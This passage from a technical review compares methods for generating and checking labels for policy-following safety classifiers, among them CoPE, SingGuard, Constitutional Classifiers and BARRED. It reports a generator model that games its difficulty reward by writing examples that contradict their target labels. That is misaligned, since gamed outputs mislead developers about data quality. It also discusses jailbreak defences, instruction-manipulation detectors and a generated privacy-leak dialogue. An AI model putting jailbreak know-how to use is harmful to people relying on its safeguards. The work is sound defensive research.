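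### CoPE's contradictory examples

Chakrabarti and colleagues call their use of opposed pairs Contradictory Example Training. For each of seven subjects, they started with a moderate "seed" policy, which gave them plenty of prohibitions and exceptions to change, and wrote four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. To make a policy more permissive, they removed or narrowed its prohibitions and added or widened its exceptions. To make it stricter, they did the reverse. In their example, a very permissive hate-speech policy prohibits only violent threats against a few groups, while a very strict one prohibits microaggressions against many.

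The team labeled each variant using Binocular Labeling, which compares labels under two wordings, but kept the reworded text as the final policy. The five policies on a subject therefore differ in phrasing even where they agree in meaning. For some subjects, the team then made three to five smaller edits to each of the five, for example by removing two protected groups from a list and keeping a third. They left the rest of the wording unchanged so that a change of a few words could reverse a label. This gave those subjects about 15 to 25 policies each, all with labels for the same posts.

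When a group is removed from the list, attacks aimed only at that group become permitted, so the edit itself determines the correct label for those posts. The team had SafetyKit, their GPT-4 labelling tool, relabel the posts under the edited policy rather than computing these labels from the edit, and people reviewed the differences. The new labels are therefore a model's judgements, partly corrected by people. A labeller that leans towards convention would keep flagging attacks aimed only at the removed group. If SafetyKit did this, those labels did not change, so the reviewers had no difference to check.

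Removing a protected group from a policy can only make the policy more permissive, so if a post's label changes from permitted to prohibited after the edit, at least one of its two labels must be wrong. A program could find all such posts without annotators.

The team fine-tuned the student, Google's Gemma 2 9B, to return a single token, 0 or 1. They held back random sets of posts and policy variants for testing. The table gives F1 scores in percent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are general-purpose models that received the policy in the prompt. The last column shows the higher score from two fixed-category models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, where the paper reports any.

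| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Better fixed-category model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | 52 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on every test, at a small fraction of its size. It led by 43 points on harassment, mostly because GPT-4o flagged so little. Harassment was still CoPE's lowest score, with a precision of 69%, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the subject is hard or their labels are inconsistent. They say they also evaluated violent threats and drug sales, but give no scores for either.

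CoPE's tie with GPT-4o on Ethos, a public dataset whose labels come from outside the project, is respectable. But Llama Guard 3 scored only one point lower using its built-in categories, so a model can do well on Ethos without following a written policy. On the other tests, CoPE had the advantage of training on labels from the team's own procedure, and the held-out policies were closely related to those it had trained on.

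The experiment lacks a student trained on the same posts with just one policy per subject, so nobody can tell how much of CoPE's performance comes from the contradictory examples and how much from good labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that their results validate the central premise of contradictory training, but these scores are not enough to show that. They also do not report how often CoPE labels both halves of an opposed pair correctly. If most posts have the same label under most variants, a student could reach a high F1 while rarely changing the label it gives a post when the policy changes.

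### Rules and labels written by models

*YuFeng-XGuard*, from Alibaba, also automates the editing. It starts from a labeled item and prompts a teacher model, such as Qwen3-32B, to write several rules for it. A rule can add a new category, or broaden or narrow an existing one. The prompt specifies whether the rules should reverse or preserve the original label. For a harmless text, the teacher may have to write a rule that bans it, or broaden a category without covering the text. Rules of the second kind keep the student from learning that a new rule always applies to the item it came with.

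A teacher model that writes a bad rule may also invent a justification for the verdict the rule was supposed to produce. The team therefore calls the teacher again with only the item and the rules, and uses the new verdict as the label. A larger model then checks this verdict against the rules, and the team discards the example if the two models disagree.

Discarding items on which the teacher and the judge disagree can leave training data that reflects the models' usual judgments more than the policy does. Suppose a narrowed rule allows 100 items that models usually flag. The teacher wrongly flags 20 of them. The judge makes the same mistake on 15 of those, catches the other five, and wrongly disputes five of the teacher's correct labels. The filter removes the ten disputed items, leaving 15 wrong labels out of 90, or about 17%, compared with 20% before. Most of the errors survive because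 both models make them, and the filter also discards five correct examples of the unusual rule.

The team's own tests suggest that this could be a serious problem. In one test, where the rules broadened or narrowed existing categories, Qwen3-32B, the team's example of a teacher, had a recall of 0.96 with reasoning switched on but a precision of only 0.64, so more than a third of what it flagged was allowed. If it labelled the training items this badly, the judge had many wrong labels to catch. The team doesn't explain how it produced the test's answer key, which may also contain errors.

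YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on the same test was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but if half the items were violations, a model could score 0.67 by flagging all of them. A second test added a new category of prohibited goods for an online shop. YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.91, while the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 0.49 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. The training seems to make a fast model follow policies roughly as well as a model of the same size that reasons first, though it works much better for a new prohibition than for a changed boundary.

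*SingGuard* edits the policy shown to the student and recomputes the training label each time. The simplest edits show only part of the default policy, or a single rule. If an item broke only a rule that is now missing, its label becomes "safe" without a new judgement. Other edits broaden a rule, add an exemption, change the priority of rules, or change what evidence or intent a rule requires. For these edits, a person or a model has to judge whether the item breaks the new policy.

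SingGuard's developers also have a teacher model write entirely new rules, such as rules against certain behaviour in sport or certain claims in a legal setting. The teacher proposes an intended verdict with each rule. Other models then check that the rule is general, does not duplicate an existing one and applies to the item. Before training, the developers run a final check for labels that conflict with the active rules, and discard those examples or send them back for revision.

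The developers concede that model-based checks cannot fully remove the teacher's bias. They report that their panel of labelling models reached over 90% accuracy against human labels on an internal validation set, but that figure is for ordinary safety labels, which are easier for a conventional labeller than labels under edited rules.

### One text and two questions

*Shieldstral* (2026) keeps the text fixed and changes the question. Its 3-billion-parameter model answers yes or no to questions such as "Does this content promote violence?", so the question serves as the policy. To make training pairs, a language model receives a harmless text and two neighbouring categories from a list of harms. It rewrites the text to fit the first category but not the second, and writes a question about each. The rewritten text is labelled "yes" for the first question and "no" for the second. This process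 produced about 4.4 million examples, including further "yes" labels for the broader categories that contain the first one.

The labels come from the instructions for the rewrite, so they are right only if the model followed those instructions. Neighbouring categories make this difficult. In one published example, the rewritten text encourages somebody to wait until people are asleep and then set the place on fire. The text clearly promotes violence, but whether it is also a threat depends on the definition of a threat.

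The developers make more pairs from existing datasets by asking about categories that the original annotators did not record for a post. For example, a post labelled only as violent becomes a "no" for hate speech. Like deletion, this requires a complete list of the categories that apply to each post, and an annotator who recorded the violence may have ignored a slur. The developers therefore have a language model check the labels category by category, and they drop the examples where it disagrees with the dataset. This removes some errors but makes the labels depend on a model's judgement again.

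*Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3% on a test with separately designed categories and items written by different language models. The test pairs keep the question the same and change the text, which is the reverse of the generated training pairs. The score therefore shows that the model distinguishes closely related harms, but it does not directly measure how often the model changes its answer about the same text when the question changes.

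### Training on both halves of a pair

Song and colleagues have the most reliable labels of this group, because a program computes them from recorded facts about each image, and changing the policy requires no new judgement. They also changed the training objective to compare the two halves of a pair directly.

They trained their student, PolicyShiftGuard, in two stages. In the first, it saw 3,000 examples, each with an image and a bundle of seven policies. The researchers shuffled the policies' order and identifiers, so that the student couldn't learn that a particular position or name tended to mean "block". The second stage used 3,816 examples built as matched pairs, with the same image and the same category of risk. One prompt, $q^+$, contains a policy that blocks the image, and the other, $q^-$, contains one that permits it. If $s_\theta(q)$ is the student's score for the verdict "violation",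 the pair-margin loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-[\,s_\theta(q^+)-s_\theta(q^-)\,]\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the blocking policy's score should exceed the permitting policy's.

Suppose $m=1$. If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.7, the loss is 0.7, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. A student that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is always 1. The formula doesn't require either verdict to be correct, since scores of 5 and 3 give zero loss even if both count as violations. Song and colleagues therefore add it to the ordinary training loss, along with terms for the right verdict and the right category.

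The test measure, the Policy Shift Score (PSS), also uses pairs. It groups the test examples by image and category, forms every pair whose correct labels differ, and counts a pair only if the model labels both examples correctly. It then averages the results over the groups. A model that ignores the policy scores zero. F1 is much easier to inflate. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an existing image guardrail, had an average F1 of 59.2% but a PSS of 3.2%, probably because it flagged most images under any policy.

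The table shows how the larger version of PolicyShiftGuard, with 7 billion parameters, developed. "Familiar" policies belong to families used in training, and the researchers kept "held-out" policies for testing. All scores are percentages.

| Model | F1, familiar | PSS, familiar | F1, held-out | PSS, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
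| After the first stage | 87.8 | 83.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| After the second stage (PolicyShiftGuard-7B) | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the best average on both measures and does far better than its starting model. On held-out policies, Gemini 3 Flash has a higher F1, but PolicyShiftGuard gets more of the opposed pairs right. Its F1 is about 20 points lower on these policies than on familiar ones, which suggests roughly how much of its performance on familiar policies came from having been trained on them.

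The second stage raised the PSS on held-out policies by 13 points and lowered it on familiar ones by 9. That would be worthwhile for an operator with an unusual policy, but the 3-billion-parameter version showed the opposite pattern. Its second stage raised the PSS on familiar policies from 76.2% to 79.0% and slightly lowered it on held-out ones, from 52.2% to 50.5%.

Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the pair-margin loss by repeating the second stage without it. The 7B model's average F1 was 59.2% without the loss and 76.9% with it. The second stage therefore needs this term, but the 17.7-point difference overstates what the stage contributes, because the model had already reached 72.9% after the first stage. The complete second stage added 4.0 points for the 7B model and only 0.9 for the 3B model. Continued training on the matched examples without the pair-margin loss made both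 models worse than they had been after the first stage. Ordinary training on opposed pairs, which the CoPE team used, evidently does not guarantee an improvement.

Shuffling the policies had mixed effects too. It raised the 7B model's average F1 from 65.7% to 72.9%, but cut the held-out PSS from 67.2% to 57.5%. The final PSS of 70.4% is therefore only about three points above the 67.2% from plain training, which used neither shuffling nor a second stage. The main results average three evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs, and differences of a few points may be due to chance.

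### Unusual policies, or familiar ones made stricter and looser

A student that gets opposed pairs right must be using the policy, but it may be using only a crude impression of it. Suppose the policies on a subject form a ladder, each one stricter than the last. The label then depends on two numbers, the severity of the item, $h(x)$, and the tolerance of the policy, $t(p)$:

$$y=\begin{cases}\text{violation} & \text{if } h(x)>t(p),\\ \text{no violation} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

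A student could estimate how bad a post is by conventional standards and how strict the policy sounds, then compare the two. It would label every opposed pair correctly without working out what any rule forbids.

If one policy on a ladder flags post A but not post B, no other policy on that ladder can flag B but not A. One of the two forum policies at the start of this section flags the news item but not the insult, and the other does the reverse, so no single scale of severity fits both. Two policies are crossed if each flags a post that the other allows. Unconventional policies are usually crossed with the conventional one, as in the forum example.

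CoPE's four main variants per subject can nearly be ranked by strictness. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect the student to generalise to any policy between the extremes, but the forum policy isn't between them because it is stricter than usual about odds and more lenient than usual about insults. The smaller edits are more promising. If one version of a hate-speech policy protects only group A and another protects only group C, each prohibits some content that the other allows, so the student has to read the list of protected groups. These edits exist for only some of the subjects, and they all concern familiar kinds of harm.

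Shieldstral also crosses neighbouring categories, so a text about kidnapping and a text about assault swap labels when the question changes. But in the generated text pairs, every text labelled "yes" still belongs to a category on a list of recognised harms. The pairs therefore teach the student that harmful content may be irrelevant to the question, but not that an ordinary line of betting odds can be a violation.

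Song and colleagues describe two image policies that differ only in strictness. A medical policy permits nudity in medical or educational contexts, while a family-safe policy blocks it everywhere. New rules in the style of YuFeng-XGuard and SingGuard can depart further from convention because they can forbid almost anything. One example in *YuFeng-XGuard* prohibits suggestive passages that describe body parts such as collarbones with more than three adjectives. The model flagged a sentence about fingers tracing a collarbone with 90% confidence. In its explanation, it counted four adjectives for the collarbone but listed five, three of which describe the fingers. If the limit applies to each body part separately, the sentence complies. The passage is also suggestive in the ordinary sense, so the verdict doesn't show whether the model applied the rule or relied on a general impression.

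The test set in *SingGuard* allows a better comparison. It has four groups of 500 examples. In two groups, exactly one of the rules shown matches the item, so the correct answer is "unsafe". In the other two, no rule matches, so the correct answer is "safe". In each pair, one group has items that are harmful under the default policy and the other has harmless ones. The table compares accuracy when the default verdict agrees with the rules shown and when it differs, for a general-purpose model and for SingGuard in the mode that reasons through each rule.

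| Model | "Unsafe" is correct: default agrees | Default differs | "Safe" is correct: default agrees | Default differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.4% | 38.0% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| SingGuard | 75.8% | 57.0% | 91.6% | 72.2% |

SingGuard enforced the matching rules far more often than Qwen3-VL-8B, though its accuracy on the "safe" groups was slightly lower. Its average accuracy over the four groups was 74.2%, up from 64.7%. But the lean towards convention, measured as the difference in accuracy between "agrees" and "differs", did not shrink. It averaged 17.5 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.1 for SingGuard, which is well within sampling error. The exact size of the lean is uncertain because the groups contain different items and rules, and because models proposed and checked the labels. Still, after training on edited rules, SingGuard missed 43% of the violations that its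 default policy would have allowed.

Crossed policies are easy to make from recorded facts. If the forum's administrators also record whether a post insults a member, they can write a formula that forbids insults and allows odds, another that forbids both, and a third that forbids odds only in posts by moderators. Each formula labels all 1,000 posts, and a program can select examples so that every post, and every policy, appears with both verdicts. A language model can then rewrite the formulas in ordinary prose, but the administrators would have to check that each text means the same as its formula.

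## Writing new examples for a chosen label and checking them by debate

Most labelling methods start with an item and look for its label, so they need a supply of items. A new forum has no posts, and an established one may have only a handful of fraud warnings by moderators. If one post in a thousand is such a warning, someone would have to search about 100,000 posts to find a hundred of them. A developer can instead choose the label first and have a language model write an item that deserves it. An ordinary labeller computes $y=L(p,x)$ from a policy $p$ and an item $x$. A generator $G$ works from the policy and a chosen label:

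$$x \sim G(p,y).$$

The developer can then generate as many violations and permitted items as the student needs, including combinations that rarely occur. But each label only records what the generator was asked to write, so it is wrong whenever the generator fails to follow the instruction. A model asked for a permitted post about football may mention betting odds, and the post will enter the training data as "no violation" unless a later check catches it.

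### Anthropic's lists of allowed and forbidden content

Anthropic used this approach on a large scale in early 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that make a language model answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. Their policy, called a "constitution", lists what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

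A model without safety training wrote queries for the categories on both lists, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals, because a refusal in place of a harmful answer would be wrongly labeled harmful. The team made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and by disguising them with known jailbreaks, which should not change the labels. They also added harmless text from other sources to reduce false alarms.

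The paper describes no check on the labels other than the refusal filter, though Anthropic withheld some details for security. The labels were evidently good enough for this purpose. A model guarded by the resulting classifiers blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, and refused only 0.38 percentage points more of real users' traffic. However, chemical weapons are a conventional harm, so a generator that follows ordinary ideas of what is dangerous will usually produce examples that match the target label, which is not true for the forum policy.

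*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which kept this way of making data but changed the classifiers. The new classifier reads the model's answer together with the user's request, so it can recognise answers in code. A classifier that needs very little compute screens all traffic by reading the guarded model's internal activations, and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger one. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

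The team tried training the smaller classifier on probabilities from a larger trained classifier instead of the generated data's yes-or-no labels, but the original labels worked about as well. Either few of those labels were wrong, or the larger classifier had learned the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could generate data aimed at the intended boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

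### Why hard examples are often wrong ones

Examples near a policy's boundary teach a student model the most about it, but a generator is also most likely to miss its target label there. This problem was severe in an experiment at Apple. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, rewarded a generator for writing examples that were difficult for their classifier. They measured difficulty by the classifier's loss, $-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the generator's target label.

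Suppose the generator has to write a safe prompt. It earns a reward of 0.69 for a borderline prompt that the classifier gives a 50% chance of being safe, and 4.6 for an obviously dangerous one that the classifier gives a 1% chance. The generator therefore gains far more by writing a prompt that doesn't match the label than by writing a good borderline case. Ilin and colleagues found that their generator did this, producing unsafe text when the label was "safe" and safe text when it was "unsafe".

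The student also got worse. Its F1 on ToxicChat, a dataset of real requests to a chatbot, was 0.69 before it trained on any of this generator's output. It fell to 0.57 when the generator had been trained on hard cases but not yet with rewards, stayed at 0.57 after the generator's first round of rewards, and fell to 0.47 after the second. The first drop may reflect a poorly chosen decision threshold, because a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold improved at that stage. After the second round, both measures were below their starting values.

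A procedure that asks for difficult examples therefore needs a separate check that each one still deserves its label.

### How BARRED makes an example

Mazza and Levi's system, BARRED, prompts a model to write boundary cases and checks them through a debate between language models. Unlike Anthropic's method, it uses only generated examples and no existing datasets. The developer supplies a written rule and a few unlabelled examples. In the experiments, OpenAI's small reasoning model GPT-5-mini played every role in the following procedure.

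1. The model proposes dimensions, which are features of an item that could affect the verdict, and the system removes near-duplicates.
2. For each dimension, the model lists possible values and estimates how likely each one is. Asking for the whole distribution brings out unusual values that a model would rarely produce if asked for one at a time.
3. The system picks a dimension, one of its values and a target label at random, with equal chances at each step.
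4. The generator writes a boundary case with that value and that label, and gives reasons for the label.
5. An advocate and two judges debate the case for up to two rounds. The advocate defends the target label throughout. One judge has instructions to favour recall, which makes it readier to find that the rule's criterion applies, and the other has instructions to be strict.
6. If both judges vote for the target label in the same round, the example enters the training set. Otherwise the generator reads the objections and revises the text, keeping the same dimension, value and label. The system discards the example after a set number of failed revisions.

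Let $r$ be the generator's reasons, $k$ the number of judges and $T$ the maximum number of rounds. Let $\chi_i^{(t)}$ be 1 if judge $i$ votes for the target label $y$ in round $t$, and 0 otherwise. The acceptance rule is then

$$\text{Valid}(x,y,r)=\mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i^{(t)}=k \text{ for some } t\le T\right].$$

With two judges and two rounds, the sum has to reach 2 at least once. The example is rejected if the judges split in both rounds or agree on the opposite label.

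The check can catch gross failures. In one case, the generator was given a rule against disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees and the target label "not disclosed", but it wrote a dialogue in which a chatbot gives out the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the example in both rounds, despite the advocate's arguments. In the revised version, the chatbot refuses to locate individuals and gives the coordinates of two service centres.

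#### One example through a revision

In a subtler case, a rule requires a customer-service chatbot to reply with a fixed redirect message once a user has repeated or rephrased the same message three times. The system drew the target label "no violation" and the value that swapping a word for its opposite changes a message's meaning, so the new message shouldn't count as a repeat.

The generator wrote a conversation about parlays, bets that combine several predictions (called legs) and pay out only if all of them come true. The user asks whether adding legs increases the potential payout, then whether adding legs decreases it, then whether removing legs lowers it. The chatbot answers each question normally.

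In the first round, one judge voted for "no violation". The other voted for "violation", because all three questions could be seen as rephrasing a single question about how the number of legs affects the payout. In the second round, the judges swapped positions. They still disagreed, so the example failed.

The generator then deleted the second question and added one at the end about cashing out a parlay early. The new conversation has only two questions about the number of legs, so it complies with the rule whether or not opposites count as repeats.

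The revised label is safe only because the revision avoided the question of whether opposites count as repeats. The rule doesn't settle that question, and the operator should. The model treated opposites one way when it listed the dimension's values, and one judge treated them the other way. The threshold is also unclear, because the paper's summary of the example permits up to three repetitions, while the rule itself applies at three. Under the summary's version, the original conversation was allowed whether or not opposites count. BARRED uses the disagreement only to repair the example, whereas in Binocular Labeling a person would have reviewed a disagreement like this and could have clarified the policy.

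### The forum's insults under debate

The same mechanism could remove the most unusual part of the forum policy from the training data. Suppose one dimension is how members treat each other, the value drawn is "insults a member for relapsing", and the target label is "no violation". Rule 3 allows insults, so a good example would be "You relapsed because you're a coward, and everyone here knows it."

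One judge applies rule 3 and votes for the target label. The other calls the post harassment. The advocate points to rule 3, and if the second judge changes its vote, the forum gains the kind of example it needs. If not, the generator's only feedback is that the post seemed too abusive, and the easiest revision is to soften it to "I'm disappointed that you relapsed again." Both judges accept that. The label is correct, but an ordinary harm classifier would have passed the softened post too. If this happened often, the training set could end up with no allowed insults, and a human audit would find nothing wrong because every label would be correct.

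Judges can also approve an example that doesn't fit its target label. Suppose the target is "no violation", the value is "news about the gambling industry", and the generator writes the post about the regulator fining Betlark. The post violates rule 1, but if both judges excuse it because news usually seems harmless, they will vote for "no violation" and the wrong label will enter the data.

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether the judges err together. Let $q$ be the share of generated examples that miss their target, $\alpha$ the probability that the judges accept an example that hit its target, and $\beta$ the probability that they accept a miss. Ignoring revisions, the share of wrong labels among accepted examples is

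$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{q\beta}{q\beta+(1-q)\alpha}.$$

The table assumes that the generator misses 20% of the time.

| Behaviour of the two judges | Hits accepted ($\alpha$) | Misses accepted ($\beta$) | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each errs independently on 10% of examples | 81% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Both err on the same 10% | 90% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Both follow convention on 40% of the posts where it differs from the policy | 60% | 40% | 14.3% |

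The last row covers only posts where policy and convention differ. On those posts, the check lowers the error rate only from 20% to 14%, and it rejects 40% of the correct examples. Independent judges would have removed nearly all the errors.

The forum could keep the generator and replace the debate. The administrators already have a formula that computes the label from four facts about a post. The generator could receive a combination of these facts to write about, and a separate model could answer questions about them without seeing the policy or the target label. No question would mention insults, so a checker's bias against them would not affect the verdict. This would work only for rules that split cleanly into facts, whereas a debate could in principle also handle a rule about tone.

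### BARRED's results

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 training examples for each of four tasks. Two tasks used the DynaBench rules about repeated messages and GPS coordinates. The third was to check whether an AI assistant's research plan follows its instructions, for instance by using only the listed tools and ending with the required tag. The fourth was to recognise health advice. They trained GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and several sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on these examples, then compared the trained models with models given the rule in a prompt instead.

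Each task had two test sets. The paper calls one of them human-curated. A procedure like BARRED's generated the other, and a person then verified it. The table gives accuracy on the human-curated sets.

| Model | Repetition (158 items) | Privacy (112) | Plans (164) | Health advice (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
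| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained with BARRED | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with BARRED | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with BARRED | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

With prompting alone, GPT-4.1-nano was barely better than chance on repetition and plans. Training it on a thousand generated examples raised it above 90% on both. Even the 3-billion-parameter student matched or beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's policy-following model, on every task. Among the methods that use no human labels for training, this is the most encouraging result for an operator who needs a fast classifier for one rule and has no labelled data.

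The claim to outperform the strongest models is weaker. On the first three tasks, the best student and GPT-5-mini are within two points of each other, a difference of about three test items at most. The paper says that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student surpasses frontier models, but on the human-curated sets it scored below GPT-5-mini on two tasks, tied on a third and won only on health advice. GPT-5-mini was also not a leading model when the paper appeared in April 2026. It is fairer to say that BARRED transferred most of GPT-5-mini's ability on these tasks to a smaller, faster model.

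Health advice is the exception, where the best student beat GPT-5-mini by 16 points, or about 32 items, even though GPT-5-mini had written and judged all the student's training data. The paper doesn't explain why. GPT-5-mini may have used a broader definition of advice than the benchmark's when it judged items alone, and the debates may have filtered out some of the examples on which the two definitions disagree.

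#### The test sets

The human-curated sets contain fewer independent items than one would expect from the name. DynaBench supplied only 34 of the 158 repetition items and 22 of the 112 privacy items, and Mazza and Levi added the rest with human annotation. They also used 82 existing plans as correct examples, after restoring a missing closing tag, and had an annotator add faults to the same plans to make 82 incorrect ones. Faults that a person plants may be easier to find than those that assistants make.

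The generated test sets favour the students even more, because they came from much the same procedure as the training data, though with different starting examples and dimensions. The best student scored 0.99 on generated health items and 0.89 on human-curated ones.

A person checked all 478 items in these generated sets, but Mazza and Levi don't report what share of the labels that person had to change. That share would have given an estimate of how often the procedure produces wrong labels. They also don't describe any human audit of the training examples.

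BARRED has not been tested on a policy like the forum's, which conflicts with safety training by permitting insults. None of the four tasks requires a model to pass something it would normally flag as harmful. The repetition rule is arbitrary, so it is a reasonable test of learning an unfamiliar requirement, but it doesn't conflict with safety training.

### How much the debate contributes

Mazza and Levi also trained student models on data made without the debate. On human-curated test items, accuracy was 0.85 with debate, 0.58 with no check, and 0.53 when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. On generated test items, the figures were 0.99, 0.65 and 0.65, respectively. Mazza and Levi don't specify the task or the student model in the results table.

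A drop of 27 points is much too large to be due to chance. If the test was balanced, the student without checked data had learned almost nothing useful. This is surprising, because students usually tolerate a fair amount of random label noise, and it suggests that the unchecked errors were mostly in one direction. The smaller difference, between no check and self-revision, is at most ten items on any of the human-curated sets and is probably due to chance. Mazza and Levi suggest that a model revising alone tends to reinforce its first judgement. That is plausible, but their results only show that self-revision didn't help.

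The experiment supports having a separate check, but it can't show whether debate adds anything beyond asking two judges. According to the published prompts, the judges see only the item and the rule in the first round, and the example is accepted at once if both vote for the target label. Arguments are used only after a first vote fails, so under the acceptance formula they can only add acceptances, which makes the filter more lenient. A comparison with two judges who vote once, with the same revisions after a failure, would show whether the second round mainly recovers good examples or lets bad ones in.

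One published debate illustrates the risk. The generated text explains what a vaccine adjuvant is (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response), and the target label is "no health advice". One judge first called the text health advice, then changed its vote because both other agents had argued that the text was purely informational. One of those agents was the advocate, which would have defended "no health advice" whatever the text said. The published prompt for the second round doesn't warn the judges about this. The final label seems right, but the judge counted a scripted opinion as independent support and could do the same for a wrong label.

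The judges are also less independent than two annotators would be, since the same model plays both judges, the advocate and the generator. Their different instructions make one judge more inclined than the other to find that a rule applies. This helps expose cases that depend on how strictly someone reads the rule, but it doesn't give the judges different ideas of harm. Mazza and Levi cite research by Wu and colleagues, who found that debates work better when the agents are diverse and reason well. Using judges from several developers would be an obvious improvement, though those models may all lean towards convention too.

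Of 1,350 recorded debates on the plan task, over 30% did not reach immediate agreement on the target label. If these debates produced all 1,000 training examples for the task, about a quarter of the debates ended in rejection.

Some of those rejections probably removed good examples. In one case from the health task, the target label was "not health advice" and the chosen value was a list of a condition's typical symptoms or the body parts it affects. The generator described the redness and discharge that go with different kinds of eye infection. The judges split in both rounds because one thought this information could influence someone's health decisions. The revised text still fits the value, since it names the kinds of infection and the part of the eye they affect, but it leaves out the symptoms. *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025) defines health advice as an explicit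 recommendation or suggestion about what a person should do. By that definition, the first version already had the correct label, and it was the more instructive example.

Losing such cases could also undermine the purpose of the dimensions. Mazza and Levi found that as they used more values, accuracy rose, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the values covered more of the test items. But they measured coverage by the values the system drew, and a revised example may keep only the easier part of its value, as the text about eye infections did. Comparing examples before and after revision would show how much variety the revisions removed.

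Both authors work for Plurai, a company with a commercial interest in custom guardrails. They have published their code and datasets, so other researchers could repeat the tests with a different judge model or add a contrary policy.

### Starting from real text

BARRED uses real examples only as a guide to subject and style. Other methods rely more heavily on real examples, mainly to make generated data resemble the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

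Cheng's team at IBM had labelled health texts written by people, but needed to recognise health advice in the output of language models. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which question each text might answer. They then put that question to the same model and kept its answer as a new example. This "backprompting" produces realistic model output, but the team did not instruct the model to preserve the original label.

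New texts often needed different labels from the texts they were based on. When Cheng and colleagues started from texts that contained health advice, only 54% of the new texts from one dataset, and 18% from another, were labelled as health advice. Copying the old labels would have mislabelled many texts, so they divided the new texts into clusters with the help of a classifier already trained for the task. A person labelled the text at the centre of each cluster, and every other text in the cluster received the same label. In a check of two texts per cluster, these labels were right 87.5%, 90% and 100% of the time for three source datasets, but the texts in the 100% case were unrelated to health.

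The resulting classifier, with about 400 million parameters, had an accuracy of 85.3% on a separate benchmark, compared with 81.6% for GPT-4o. The same classifier trained only on the original human-written data reached 81.3%. This required very little new labelling, but the clusters depended on a classifier trained on thousands of existing labels. The forum has no such classifier. Clusters would also work poorly for its policy, because a moderator's warning and a member's copy of it would almost certainly be in the same cluster and receive the same label.

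Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built guardrails for two financial applications at JPMorgan, starting from real queries that were all harmless. One guardrail detects attempts to manipulate the system's instructions, and the other detects off-topic questions. A generator reads some of the real queries and a definition of the guardrail, then writes queries that violate it. A second model, the discriminator, sees one real and one generated query, guesses which is which and explains its guess. A third model uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, so that later queries are harder to tell from real ones.

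This addresses a weakness of mixing real and generated data. If every harmless example is real and every violation is generated, the student can learn to recognise the style of generated text instead of the violation. Making the violations realistic removes much of that shortcut. But the discriminator doesn't check whether a query violates the guardrail, and the method labels everything the generator writes as a violation. Since the real queries are all harmless, a generator that imitates them closely could also start writing harmless queries, and nothing in the procedure would correct their labels.

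The more realistic data still gave better results. Lakara and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter student on real queries that people had labelled, and averaged the F1 scores for the two classes. On manipulation attempts, the full procedure scored 0.92, against 0.86 for queries generated in a single pass and 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with a prompt. On off-topic questions, the scores were 0.66, 0.45 and 0.45, in the same order. The off-topic test has only 46 violations among 200 queries, and the student's accuracy of 76% was slightly below the 77% that a classifier would get by passing everything. The student's F1 is higher than that classifier's would be, which shows that it caught some violations, but an operator would probably not consider this adequate.

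Ilin and colleagues also used real examples, keeping only generated texts that were sufficiently similar to real ones with the same label. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77. However, this filter requires correctly labelled real examples of each class, and it would tend to discard the rare combinations that an operator might have wanted a generator to produce.

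## Estimating label errors without an answer key

All of these methods leave some wrong labels in the training data, and an operator without correct answers can't count the errors directly. If several labellers judge the same posts, their agreement is some indirect evidence that their labels are correct, because labellers that are usually right will usually agree, but labellers that make the same mistakes will agree too.

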